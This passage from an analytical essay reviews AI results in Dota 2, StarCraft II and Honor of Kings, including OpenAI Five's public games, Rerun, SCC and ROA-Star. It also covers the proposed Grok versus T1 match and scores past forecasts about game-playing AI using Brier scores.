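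The design suited that purpose quite well. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had turned off the bots' learning, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever worked. A public leaderboard showed the results, and players compared notes on the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. Packt Hub wrote instead that the bots were still learning, perhaps because OpenAI's separate training run continued until April 22.

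The bots played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 and losing 42, which gives the widely reported win rate of 99.4 percent. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes right after the draft. Without those games, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. Leaving them out probably undercounts the bots' wins, since most people who quit were presumably losing.

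It took 459 games and just over six hours for anyone to beat the bots. According to ONE Esports, Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, did it first, in a game that lasted 45 minutes. Only three teams had won by the time the bots had played 1,000 games. By the end of the weekend, 29 teams had won, fewer than one in 100 of those who tried.

Most of the winners were very strong players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 115 people took part in a win, with an average rating of 6,500. In 2018, OpenAI had placed 5,500 at the 99th percentile. Even teams with at least one win won only 24 percent of their games, so they lost about 133 of roughly 175.

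One team won ten games in a row, but reports disagree about the others. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three more teams won three in a row, but this can't be right if 29 teams shared 42 wins. One win for each team leaves 13. The team with ten wins accounts for nine of those, leaving four, and three teams with three wins each would need six. So at most two other teams can have won three games, and at least 24 of the 29 must have won exactly once.

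### How one team kept winning

The team with ten wins used the split pushing that critics had said the hero pool discouraged. According to ONE Esports, the team's players went down one of the lanes, attacked buildings and avoided fighting the bots as a group. They also intercepted the bots' creeps before they could reach the team's base, as OG had done in its first game. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots could reach the base and still struggle to destroy it.

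The players used invisibility to attack buildings and escape before the bots could catch them, and the bots never dealt with this properly. The bots were also slow to defend their ancient, the building whose destruction loses the game. The players bought items that increase damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed.

The bots' training probably left them poorly prepared for this. In self-play, their opponents mostly favored large group fights too, so the bots would rarely have faced one that refused to fight and attacked buildings instead. The training included no exploiter agents to search for this weakness. OpenAI's Greg Brockman also blamed the scripts, calling them a "clear weakness" that more training would not fix. But he thought the bots could learn to handle invisibility.

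Ten straight wins are very unlikely to be luck. If the team had won at the 24 percent rate of the winning teams as a whole, its chance of winning any particular ten games in a row would have been less than one in a million. Even a team that won 74 percent of its games would do so only about one time in 20. With this approach, the team was therefore probably a clear favorite against bots that almost everyone else lost to.

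No one could have learned this from the bots' average win rate. Teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so the 99.4 percent figure mostly describes people who tried once or twice and gave up. If one team out of 3,000 found a method that always works and played ten games with it, the program's win rate over 7,000 games would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. The average helps predict how the next random team will do, but one dependable method is enough to show that people can beat the program reliably.

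Brockman emphasized that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that defeat ordinary game bots. This is fair, since players shared what they knew all weekend, and many more teams would have copied the winning trick if it had been simple. In 2017, by contrast, anyone who knew how to lure creeps away could beat the one-on-one bot. But OpenAI had set out to learn whether people could reliably beat OpenAI Five, and at least one skilled team could after less than four days. A longer test would probably have produced more such teams.

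In a post-match interview that Irpan quotes, N0tail said OG would win at least one game out of five, more out of ten, and would be winning "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He thought the bots had weaknesses in how they handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. OG never got the chance to test this, but the ten-win streak makes his forecast plausible.

The day after OG lost, Irpan also made a forecast about the public games. He fully expected somebody to find a strategy that the bots had trouble with, and he was right. But he thought the number of players would matter more than their skill, and joked that a million teams of mediocre players would have to win eventually. The results suggest that skill mattered more. Thousands of teams lost, the first winners were professionals, and the winners' average rating was more than twice the 3,000 he had in mind.

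### Rerun

On May 18, 2019, about a month after the public games, OpenAI began training a second program from scratch. Berner and colleagues called it Rerun. The original had trained for ten months while OpenAI repeatedly changed its rules, inputs and network through surgery. Rerun used the final network and the final version of the game from the start. OpenAI wanted to know how much time surgery had saved compared with starting again after each change.

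Rerun trained for about two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used by the OG match. It eventually won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped the training while Rerun was still improving, having shown that the final settings could reproduce the original's strength.

Rerun's skill declined as it began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying and an enemy can pick up. Its skill recovered in a repeat of the experiment without the weapon. The original bots had not had this problem, possibly because OpenAI introduced the weapon only after those bots had learned to share all their rewards as a team.

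Surgery had kept a strong program available throughout the project, but it also seems to have left that program weaker than a fresh start would have. This may help explain the disappointing attempt with 25 heroes, since OpenAI added the new heroes to a network that had already trained for months on the old ones. A network trained on all 25 from the beginning might have done better, but OpenAI did not test this at full scale.

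The same method could therefore produce much stronger bots than the ones that beat OG. It is less clear how much better Rerun would have done against people. MaNa's live win over AlphaStar showed that a program can do well against other programs and still have a weakness that a person can find. Berner and colleagues list no games between Rerun and a professional team, and Rerun did not take part in the public test. Rerun trained through the same kind of self-play as the original, so it may also have been weak against a team that avoided fights and went straight for the buildings.

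## Forecasts made after 2019 about top players and human limits

By the end of 2019, AI had beaten professionals at StarCraft II and a champion team at a restricted form of Dota 2, so forecasters turned to stronger opponents and stricter limits. In November 2019, a Metaculus user asked whether an AI would beat one of the ten best StarCraft II players by November 30, 2023. Metaculus recorded no such win, although one program did win a short series against a player who may well have been in the top ten. In 2025, Elon Musk proposed a League of Legends match in which an AI would see only the monitor and act no faster than a person. There was no sign of the match by December 5, 2026.

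### From "a professional" to the top ten

*When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) opened on Metaculus on November 17, 2019, two weeks after Serral's informal games against AlphaStar at BlizzCon. It required the AI to beat a top-10 player, while the site's earlier question had required only an "impressive" defeat of a professional. It attracted 154 forecasters, and on December 12, 2023, Metaculus resolved it as later than the closing date.

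The two verdicts differ mostly because of the rank requirement. CDRinfo had placed MaNa 13th in the world when he lost to AlphaStar. Another 5–0 win against him in 2020 would have been just as impressive, but it would not have counted because that rank was three places below the cutoff.

Naming the top ten also made the question depend on whether those ten people were willing to play. AlphaStar could meet hundreds of strong players anonymously on the ladder without facing one of the ten. A laboratory that wanted a clear result would have had to arrange a match.

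The title identifies the opponent but still does not specify the program's speed, its view of the map, the number of maps and races, or whether one game is enough.

The last community forecast was also later than November 30, 2023. It is weak evidence of foresight, because forecasters could keep updating until the deadline, when almost no time remained for a win. In October 2020, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* estimated that programs had taken about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, and had then kept improving for roughly two more years with "no particular end in sight".

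### SCC's four wins

On June 21, 2020, a program called StarCraft Commander (SCC) beat two Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, describe both players as winners of professional championships but give no world ranking for either, so the wins do not establish that SCC had beaten a top-ten player.

The developers, at the Beijing company inspir.ai, largely followed AlphaStar's method of imitation and then league training. Each agent gained about 30 years of playing experience, compared with up to 200 for the first AlphaStar agents.

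The team also changed how it trained exploiters. An AlphaStar exploiter started from the network that imitated people and had to find a weakness by itself. Some of SCC's exploiters started as copies of the current main agent and received extra reward for following a particular human strategy, such as the Reaper rush, an early attack with fast Terran soldiers. Exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely discovered how to do this rush well. With guidance they became good at it, and the main agent learned a defense that also worked against people.

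All of SCC's games against people were Terran against Terran on one map, Triton, through the raw interface. SCC had no fixed limit on actions per minute (APM). Its average rose from 250 to around 400 APM during training, and its peak stayed below 1,000. Wang and colleagues describe these speeds as comparable to those of top human players, but researchers at the Chinese company Tencent wrote in a later StarCraft paper that SCC was faster than people by a large margin. As with AlphaStar, averages and peaks alone aren't enough to settle the disagreement.

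TIME and TooDming thought SCC's unit control had room for improvement, but were more impressed by how it expanded its economy while constantly harassing them. It also beat TIME using large numbers of Vikings (aircraft that can land and fight on the ground), which human players seldom do. This makes it less likely that SCC won only by clicking faster, though the players' comments come from the developers' own account.

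Earlier versions of SCC had been less dominant. They won 17 of 20 test games against four ladder players, but a Grandmaster rated 5,500, more than 800 points below TLO's usual rating, won two of five games. SCC trained for about 19 more days after that match, so it was probably much stronger when it played the professionals. Even so, two games are too few for a professional to learn how a program plays, and SCC used one of three main agents, selected at random, for each test game.

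### ROA-Star learns to scout

Tencent's program, ROA-Star, was tested much more thoroughly. Huang, Wu and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They had reviewed AlphaStar's ladder games and found that it was weak against the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive cannons next to the enemy's base. AlphaStar scouted too little to notice the cannons in time.

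Part of the problem was the exploiters. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, much as *TStarBot-X* had argued. The researchers therefore had most of ROA-Star's exploiters each practice one of 193 strategies taken from human games. Some practiced strategies that the main agent already won with often, looking for small improvements that would beat it. Others practiced strategies that the main agent played badly, because it was probably also unprepared to face them.

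ROA-Star also learned to predict what its opponent had hidden in the fog of war. The team trained a predictor on human games and measured its error by the cross-entropy:

H = −Σ yᵢ log Pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if possibility i is true and 0 if it is false, and Pᵢ is the probability the predictor gave it. If the predictor gives 20 percent to the correct answer, the error is about 1.6. If a scout then sees a revealing building and the probability rises to 90 percent, the error falls to about 0.1. During training, the agent earned a reward when the error fell within the next 30 seconds, so it learned to send scouts where they were likely to find something useful.

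In one experiment, an agent without the predictor won 22 percent of its games against an opponent that specialized in Stalkers. An agent trained with the predictor and the scouting reward won 52 percent.

The complete ROA-Star system was also much harder to exploit than the rebuilt AlphaStar. After ten days of training, the rebuilt AlphaStar won an average of 70 percent of its games against all the agents from both leagues, but only 1 percent against its most difficult opponent. ROA-Star won 84 percent on average and 44 percent against its most difficult opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar was a copy trained on Tencent's hardware, not the program that DeepMind put on the ladder.

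### Sixty-five games against professionals

Huang and colleagues recognized that people find a program's weaknesses by playing it repeatedly. They invited three Chinese professionals to play 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart, and encouraged them to try different methods. The players could watch recordings of their games during the breaks. The team then invited herO, a much higher-ranked player, to play two best-of-three series.

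| Program | Opponent | Rank among Protoss players | Program's wins–losses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SCC | TIME | Plays Terran | 2–0 |
| SCC | TooDming | Plays Terran | 2–0 |
| ROA-Star | Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| ROA-Star | Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| ROA-Star | MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |
| ROA-Star | herO | 2 | 3–2 |

ROA-Star played all its games as Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. It had to wait at least 130 milliseconds between actions, which allows about 38 actions in five seconds. This limit was considerably looser than that of AlphaStar's ladder version, which could take 22 actions in the same time, although ROA-Star's average stayed below 240 actions per minute.

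Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman, but it won only 35 of these 65 games, or 54 percent. If the program and its opponents were equally strong, it would still win at least 35 almost a third of the time.

ROA-Star led all three Chinese players early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Since it finished level with Jieshi and MacSed after starting ahead, each of them must have won more than half of the later games. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat it continuously. That may be right, but the players might have come out ahead in a longer test.

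### Was herO in the top ten?

ROA-Star won its first series against herO 2–0 and lost the second 1–2. herO had won DreamHack Masters Atlanta, a major tournament, in 2022. His rank of second comes from Aligulac, a website that rates StarCraft professionals. The list Huang and colleagues used covers only Protoss players and appears to be sorted by strength against Protoss, so it doesn't give his overall rank. Still, a player near the top of that list could easily have been among the ten best in the world.

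NeurIPS accepts papers months before the conference, so the match almost certainly took place before the Metaculus deadline. Metaculus resolved the question negatively, but if herO was in the top ten at the time of the match, ROA-Star had done what the question's title describes.

There are reasonable grounds for not counting the series, since ROA-Star played one race on one map and lost the rematch, and herO stood to gain only $100 from each series he won. But the title does not mention maps or rematches, and people had counted AlphaStar's wins over MaNa despite similar restrictions. Forecasters could also easily have missed the result against herO, which appeared in the appendix of a technical paper, whereas AlphaStar's first wins became famous as soon as DeepMind broadcast them.

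### Forty heroes in another game

Tencent also tried to address the complaint that OpenAI Five had mastered only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Its test game was Honor of Kings, a mobile MOBA. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) described a program that played one-on-one matches and that Tencent tested against professionals and top amateurs. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the work to teams of five and a pool of 40 heroes.

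With 40 heroes, there are 658,008 ways to choose the first team and 324,632 ways to choose the second from the rest. That makes about 214 billion match-ups, some 44,000 times as many as with OpenAI's 17 heroes. OpenAI had evaluated every match-up before the draft, but doing the same for 40 heroes would take nearly seven years at one millisecond each. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) explains that Tencent's program instead drafted with a tree search, which explores promising sequences of choices without evaluating them all.

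Tencent also introduced heroes differently from OpenAI, which had added new heroes to a network already trained on the old ones. Tencent divided its 40 heroes into four groups of ten and first trained a "teacher" network on a single fixed match-up within each group, so the teachers could learn how individual heroes worked before the system had to handle billions of combinations.

Tencent's pool of 40 heroes in Honor of Kings is good evidence that reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to 17 heroes. It also fits Berner and colleagues' prediction that a larger pool would slow training only moderately. It does not show that OpenAI Five could have played all of Dota 2, because that is a different game and its 117 heroes would allow about 100,000 times as many match-ups as 40.

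### Language models and StarCraft

AlphaStar, SCC and ROA-Star each learned a single game. Researchers have also begun to use general language models, which learn mainly from text, in StarCraft II. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, uses one to adjust a program's policy during play.

Documented wins by general language models over StarCraft II professionals are hard to find, and the 2025 review still presents AlphaStar's victories as the milestone for the game. StarCraft is awkward for a model that produces text because the game continues while the model writes. Leaving the fine control to a faster program avoids much of this problem, but a win would then not show that the language model could play the whole game alone.

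### The League of Legends challenge

Sheep Esports reported that Elon Musk wrote on X on November 25, 2025, that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would try to beat the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side MOBA like Dota 2. Musk wanted to test a general model under conditions that none of the earlier programs had met.

The post required Grok to look at the monitor only through a camera, "seeing no more than what a person with 20/20 vision would see", as quoted in GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*. Grok was also not allowed to react or click faster than a person. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that Grok would have no direct access to the game's code or data.

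The camera would have ruled out the direct data feed that OpenAI Five had against OG. It also resembles the video condition in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The speed limit is less precise, because it does not specify whether Grok would have to slow down in a crowded fight, as people do.

Musk also said that Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, but he did not say how much experimenting it could do. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of self-play were a form of experimenting, and a model that needed a similar amount would be much less remarkable than one that learned League of Legends in a few hours.

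T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, replied that it was ready and asked whether Musk was. Riot co-founder Marc Merrill answered "Let's Discuss", and PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports* criticized his answer for lending the proposal legitimacy. At a press conference in Seoul on December 18, T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, acknowledged that AI may have beaten humans at chess but said he believed T1 could win the match, Outlook Respawn reported.

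Both sides showed interest in these replies but did not settle a date, a format or the number of games. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, which would have left several months for a match.

### What a 3 percent chance meant

Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* (2026) let traders bet on the outcome starting on February 12, 2026. By August, the price implied a 3 percent chance that Grok would win. Traders had exchanged only about $79,000 in total, so a few people could have strongly influenced the price.

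It would be a mistake to read this as a 3 percent chance that Grok would win if it played. The market pays out on "No" if no match takes place by the end of the year, so its price combines two probabilities:

P(Yes) = P(match) × P(Grok wins, if there is a match)

If traders thought a match had a 10 percent chance of happening, a price of 3 percent would imply that Grok had a 30 percent chance of winning it. If they thought a match had a 50 percent chance of happening, Grok's chance of winning would be only 6 percent. The low price could reflect doubts about Grok's ability, doubts that anyone would organize a match, or both.

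The market's rules also differ from Musk's challenge, as they require an official defeat of T1 in a League of Legends match but do not mention the camera or the speed limit. A win with a direct data feed could have counted on Polymarket while failing Musk's conditions. T1 was also no longer the obvious choice for "best human team" by the end of the year. 정 (2026) reported in *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승* that Gen.G and the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming had reached the 2026 world championship final.

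No news outlet appears to have reported a match between Grok and T1 by December 5, 2026. T1 had an exhibition near Barcelona that day, but its scheduled opponents were three European teams of human players, according to *T1, 레드불 리그서 유럽 3팀 연달아 상대…레클레스는 Karmine Corp와 만날 수도* (정, 2026). That left 26 days in the year, which was very little time to arrange a match with no announced date or format.

### Could AI not win, or did the labs stop trying?

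For League of Legends, the missing match says almost nothing about ability. The StarCraft record contains evidence of both real weaknesses and declining effort.

AlphaStar lost about a third of its final ladder games in 2019, so DeepMind had more to do before its program could reliably beat champions. ROA-Star's results suggest that a lack of training was not the only problem. ROA-Star had better exploiters and a special reward for scouting, but professionals well below the top still caught up with it within 20 games. Those games used one race on one map, and preparing for every race and a changing set of maps would have been harder.

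But the laboratories that had gone furthest stopped trying. DeepMind declared its challenge complete, and OpenAI stopped competing after it beat OG. Later teams generally had less computing power. *TStarBot-X* reports that one round of exploiter training on AlphaStar's schedule would have taken more than ten days, which the team considered intolerable. ROA-Star's main agent processed less than a quarter as many game steps as AlphaStar's, and its league trained four agents at a time instead of twelve.

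Tencent could have used more hardware for ROA-Star. Its one-on-one program for Honor of Kings used 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics processors, while ROA-Star's four agents together used about 18,400 cores and 256 graphics processors. The comparison is rough because the projects had different aims, but it suggests that StarCraft was not Tencent's top priority for its hardware.

Loss of interest therefore seems the better explanation for why nobody staged a public match against a top-ten player under tournament conditions, but it explains less well why the programs failed to dominate the professionals they did play. ROA-Star's 2–0 win over herO suggests that a program could already beat a top player once by 2023. The five games against herO were too few to show whether a program could keep winning after such a player had studied it.

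## Scoring the forecasts by their own wording

The 2016 survey's StarCraft task was to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, playing from a video of the screen. No program has publicly done this, but the survey asked when it would become feasible, and a laboratory may have been able to do it but never tried. The median answer gave a 90 percent chance that the task would be feasible by mid-2026, ten years after the survey. Whether that was an excellent forecast or a poor one depends on whether the task was feasible by then. Most of the other forecasts are easier to score, although several are right or wrong depending on how strictly one reads them.

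### How the Brier score works

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is

B = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. Someone who made several forecasts gets the average of their scores. A forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

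The score also gives people a reason to report what they really believe. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecast of p will on average score

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when p equals q. The second part remains even if the forecaster knows the exact odds.

### The survey task, clause by clause

Three programs came closest to meeting the task. The table compares their best results with each of its conditions.

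| Condition | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, 2019 ladder | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human players | MaNa, 13th in the world | Ladder players, including some professionals | herO, second among Protoss players |
| At least half the games | 5 of 5 | 61 of 90 | 3 of 5 |
| Video of the screen | No | No | No |

"Best human players" could mean professionals in general, the top ten or so, or only the world champion. AlphaStar's wins over MaNa satisfy the first meaning but not the last. The ladder version doesn't satisfy the last meaning either, because it reached its rank mostly by beating people well below the champions.

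DeepMind's descriptions don't help much in scoring the forecasts. In October 2019 DeepMind called AlphaStar the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". It had used the same phrase in January, in a passage AI Impacts quotes, about matches limited to one map and one race. By October it called that earlier version "preliminary" and the full game a much greater challenge. A program can also reach the top league and still lose to the best players in it.

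ROA-Star's 3–2 record against herO fits the middle meaning best, and ROA-Star won more than half the games. But five games is a small sample, and a program with only a 35 percent chance of winning each game would still win at least three of the five about a quarter of the time. All five games were also Protoss against Protoss on one map, while the survey task has no such limits.

None of the programs played from video. Patrick Levermore, who scored the survey in 2023, took the video requirement to apply only during a match, so a program could train on other data. That reading allows a program to imitate recorded games. The requirement also covers only what the program receives, so the program could presumably send its commands directly instead of moving a mouse.

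AlphaStar would still have failed, because the December agents used information that a video of a player's screen would not have contained. They received details from the whole visible map, which *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) compares to zooming out as far as possible. The version with a camera restriction had less of this advantage, and it lost its only game against MaNa.

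### Was it feasible anyway?

The respondents were forecasting what a leading lab could build within a year if it chose to, so the lack of a demonstration doesn't settle whether the forecasts were right.

A reader who commented on Levermore's scoring gave one argument for feasibility. DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed because a computer that wins by being fast is boring, and the commenter saw no reason why an unlimited version couldn't beat the best humans. The commenter added that a lab could then train an image classifier to turn the picture into the kind of data AlphaStar used. The commenter thought either judgment was reasonable, depending on whether the task implied a realistic speed limit and how strictly one defines "feasible".

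The commenter's forecast sets no limit on the AI's speed, which counts in the commenter's favor. But removing the speed limit from DeepMind's agents might not have helped them, since agents without one did worse against other programs in the company's experiments.

Building the image classifier is harder than it sounds. Recognizing a Stalker in a picture is easy, but units overlap in a large battle, and a program that sees only one part of the map has to remember what it saw elsewhere and decide where to look next. The version of AlphaStar that had to choose where to look lost to MaNa, which suggests that this matters, although it had also trained for less time than the agents that beat him.

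The timeline also weakens the argument. DeepMind took almost three years after announcing its partnership with Blizzard to reach Grandmaster, and it still could not beat the champions. It seems unlikely that it could have finished the rest, including the video, within another year, so the task was probably not feasible in 2019.

By mid-2026 the case was much stronger. A lab could start from published methods, including Tencent's improved exploiters, and had far better image recognition and far more computing power than DeepMind had in 2019. ROA-Star had taken three of five games from herO after processing less than a quarter as many game steps as AlphaStar. The task also doesn't require a program to keep winning after the players have studied it, which ROA-Star struggled to do. A well-funded lab could probably have done the task within a year, but this is a judgment, since nobody ran the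 experiment.

### What the survey's answers score

Respondents who answered in years gave medians of 2, 5 and 10 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, according to AI Impacts. These work as three separate forecasts, for mid-2018, mid-2021 and mid-2026. Their scores depend on when the task became feasible:

| When the task became feasible | 10% by mid-2018 | 50% by mid-2021 | 90% by mid-2026 | Average |
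|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By mid-2018 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Between mid-2018 and mid-2026 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Not by mid-2026 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The top row applies if beating MaNa was enough. AlphaStar did that about six months after mid-2018, and the respondents had given the task only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by then. A very generous reading of the task therefore gives them the same poor average score as a very strict one, 0.36, which is also what someone would get by picking among 10, 50 and 90 percent at random. They did well only if the task became feasible somewhere in between, which seems most likely.

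Respondents who answered in probabilities gave a median of 70 percent for mid-2026, which scores 0.09 if the task was feasible and 0.49 if it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues report 55 percent for the same group, which scores 0.20 and 0.30 respectively. The respondents' other answers were for 2036 and 2066, so it is too early to score those.

We can compare the two groups without a firm verdict on whether the task was feasible by mid-2026. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it was should expect the 90 percent forecast, from people who answered in years, and the 70 percent forecast, from people who answered in probabilities, to both score 0.17. The people who answered in years look better if the chance is higher than that, and the other group looks better if it is lower.

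If a lab began work in mid-2026 and succeeded by mid-2027, its success would show that the task had been feasible at the ten-year mark. The strict verdict in December 2026 is therefore "not demonstrated so far" rather than "no".

### How other people judged it

In April 2020, Katja Grace, who had helped run the survey, wrote that AI seemed "close on Starcraft" but that as far as she knew nobody had met the task exactly as stated. She made the remark at the end of *Atari early* (Grace 2020), which is mostly about whether DeepMind's Agent57 had made the survey's Atari task feasible.

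Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on 57 Atari games, but the task covered all Atari games. Grace noted that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 more or less at random from 123 suitable games. A program that could play those could probably play the others with little extra work, so she thought the full task was more likely than not feasible. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to StarCraft, because the professionals AlphaStar beat were not a random sample of the best players and did not include those at the very top.

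Later that year, Korzekwa (2020) took a different approach at AI Impacts, where Grace worked, and estimated how long AI had taken to cross the range of human ability at StarCraft. Korzekwa dated the end of that range to 2018, when AlphaStar beat MaNa. The table on the AI Impacts page labels everything after 2018 "above superhuman", but Korzekwa is much more cautious in the text, noting that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit and that beating him did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general. The comparison would also be less favorable to AlphaStar if it could not give commands faster than a person.

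Grace and Korzekwa were answering different questions, so they do not really disagree. Korzekwa needed a rough date for when AI reached a high professional level. An error of a year or two makes little difference to a span of about 21 years, but it can decide whether a forecast with a deadline was right. Anyone who treats "superhuman" in the table as the answer to the survey question ignores both the video condition and the requirement to beat the best players.

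Zhang and colleagues also thought AlphaStar had fallen short of the very best players. They mistakenly wrote that it used video input. It used the raw interface, which would have given them a second reason for the same verdict.

### Levermore's change of mind

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) is the most complete attempt at scoring, covering all 32 of the survey's tasks. When Levermore published it on March 1, 2023, he counted StarCraft as achieved and gave the experts an average Brier score of 0.19. Two days later he changed StarCraft to not achieved, and the score rose to 0.21.

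Levermore made the change after a commenter, almost certainly the blogger Scott Alexander, objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of players but not the champions, and that there had been no visible progress since. The commenter accepted that a year of concerted effort might be enough but called this speculative. Levermore replied that "the best human players" could mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, but should probably mean the very best. He added that AlphaStar had reached a top-20 score and beaten Serral only two times out of three, with Serral under heavy restrictions.

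These details are doubtful. AlphaStar placed about 63rd in Europe with its best race, not in the top 20, and reliable accounts of its games against Serral are hard to find. Winning two games out of three would also meet the requirement to win half, so the problem would be the restrictions on Serral, not the score. The verdict is still right if the task has to be demonstrated, but the video condition supports it better. Levermore mentioned that condition in the same reply, but only to explain how he had interpreted a different task.

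Levermore counted a task as feasible by a given date only if a lab had publicly achieved it no later than a year after that date. When he scored the forecasts in February 2023, he was therefore testing their predictions for about 5.5 years after the survey. He acknowledged that this standard was conservative, because labs might not have attempted a feasible task or might have kept a success private.

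### The task that moved the score

The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 entirely because Levermore changed the verdict on whether AI could explain its moves in computer games. Levermore changed the StarCraft verdict at the same time, but that did not contribute to the rise.

Levermore's method rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, and rounded anything below 10 percent up to 10 percent. The StarCraft forecast had reached 50 percent at five years, so at 5.5 years it counted as 50 percent and scored 0.25 whether or not AI had achieved the task. The forecast for the explanation task reached 10 percent at five years and 50 percent at ten, so it counted as 10 percent. When Levermore decided that AI could do that task after all, the forecast's score went from 0.01 to 0.81.

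The complete calculation is short. Of the 32 tasks, 24 counted as 10 percent forecasts, seven as 50 percent and one as 90 percent. In Levermore's edited version, six of the 24 had happened, and so had the 90 percent task, winning at poker. The average is

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 = 0.21

Counting the explanation task as not achieved gives a total of 6.00 and an average of 0.19. The number of achieved tasks stayed at ten because the explanation task replaced StarCraft on the list.

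Even without the rounding, the StarCraft result would have had little effect on the average score. A curve through the median answers gives about a 56 percent chance that AI would achieve the task within 5.5 years. That forecast scores 0.19 if AI achieved the task and 0.32 if it didn't, which changes the average over 32 tasks by only 0.004.

Alexander published his own scoring of the 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk. He also counts StarCraft as not achieved, so the forecast was too early. He lists the even-chance date as 2020, which seems to be a slip, because the median answer was five years and he converts the same answer to 2021 for other tasks. The forecast counts as too early with either date.

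### All the forecasts together

The next table judges the forecasts under a lenient and a strict reading. Under the lenient reading, any convincing win over a professional counts, whatever the restrictions, and the date of play determines whether it met the deadline. Under the strict reading, there must be public evidence by the deadline, and demanding words such as "best" are taken literally. Forecasts without a probability have no Brier score. If the two readings give different scores, the lenient score comes first.

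| Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, 2015: Atari research leads to StarCraft in five or ten years | Happened, earlier than expected | Too vague to check | – |
| 2016 survey: 10% by mid-2018 | Feasible | Not feasible | 0.81 / 0.01 |
| 2016 survey: 50% by mid-2021 | Feasible | Not demonstrated | 0.25 |
| 2016 survey: 90% by mid-2026 | Feasible | Not demonstrated so far | 0.01 / 0.81 |
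| 2016 survey, other wording: 70% by mid-2026 | Feasible | Not demonstrated so far | 0.09 / 0.49 |
| Brundage: 60% that a top-three bot in 2017 uses deep learning | Yes, judged by progress on smaller tasks | No | 0.16 / 0.36 |
| Brundage: 50% that AI beats a professional by the end of 2018 | Yes | No, not public in time | 0.25 |
| Churchill, 2017: five to ten years to trounce a leading professional | Happened in 2018, years early | Open until 2027 | – |
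| Churchill, 2017: five years to beat a human | Happened early | No, if it means a champion | – |
| Byun, 2017: no win over a professional in his lifetime | Wrong | Wrong, after the 2019 ladder games | – |
| Song, 2017: humans might start losing within three or four years | Right | Right | – |
| Slashdot commenter, 2017: complete dominance by November 27, 2020 | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Metaculus: median date of August 8, 2019, for an "impressive" win | About six months late | Depends on "impressive" | – |
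| Irpan, 2018: about 50% that OpenAI meets its August goal | No | No | 0.25 |
| Metaculus: 89% that OpenAI Five wins most of its matches at The International | No | No | 0.79 |
| Fogged, 2018: the bots will win there | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| Irpan, 2019: about 55% that AlphaStar can beat any professional within a year, with tighter speed limits | No | No | 0.30 |
| Irpan, July 2019: AlphaStar already beats everyone in blind games | Wrong | Wrong | – |
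| Irpan, April 2019: someone will find a strategy that troubles OpenAI Five | Right | Right | – |
| N0tail, 2019: OG would win very reliably after 50 games | Untested | Untested | – |
| Korzekwa's respondents, 2019: clearly better than the best humans, from the screen and at human speed, by early 2021 | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated | – |
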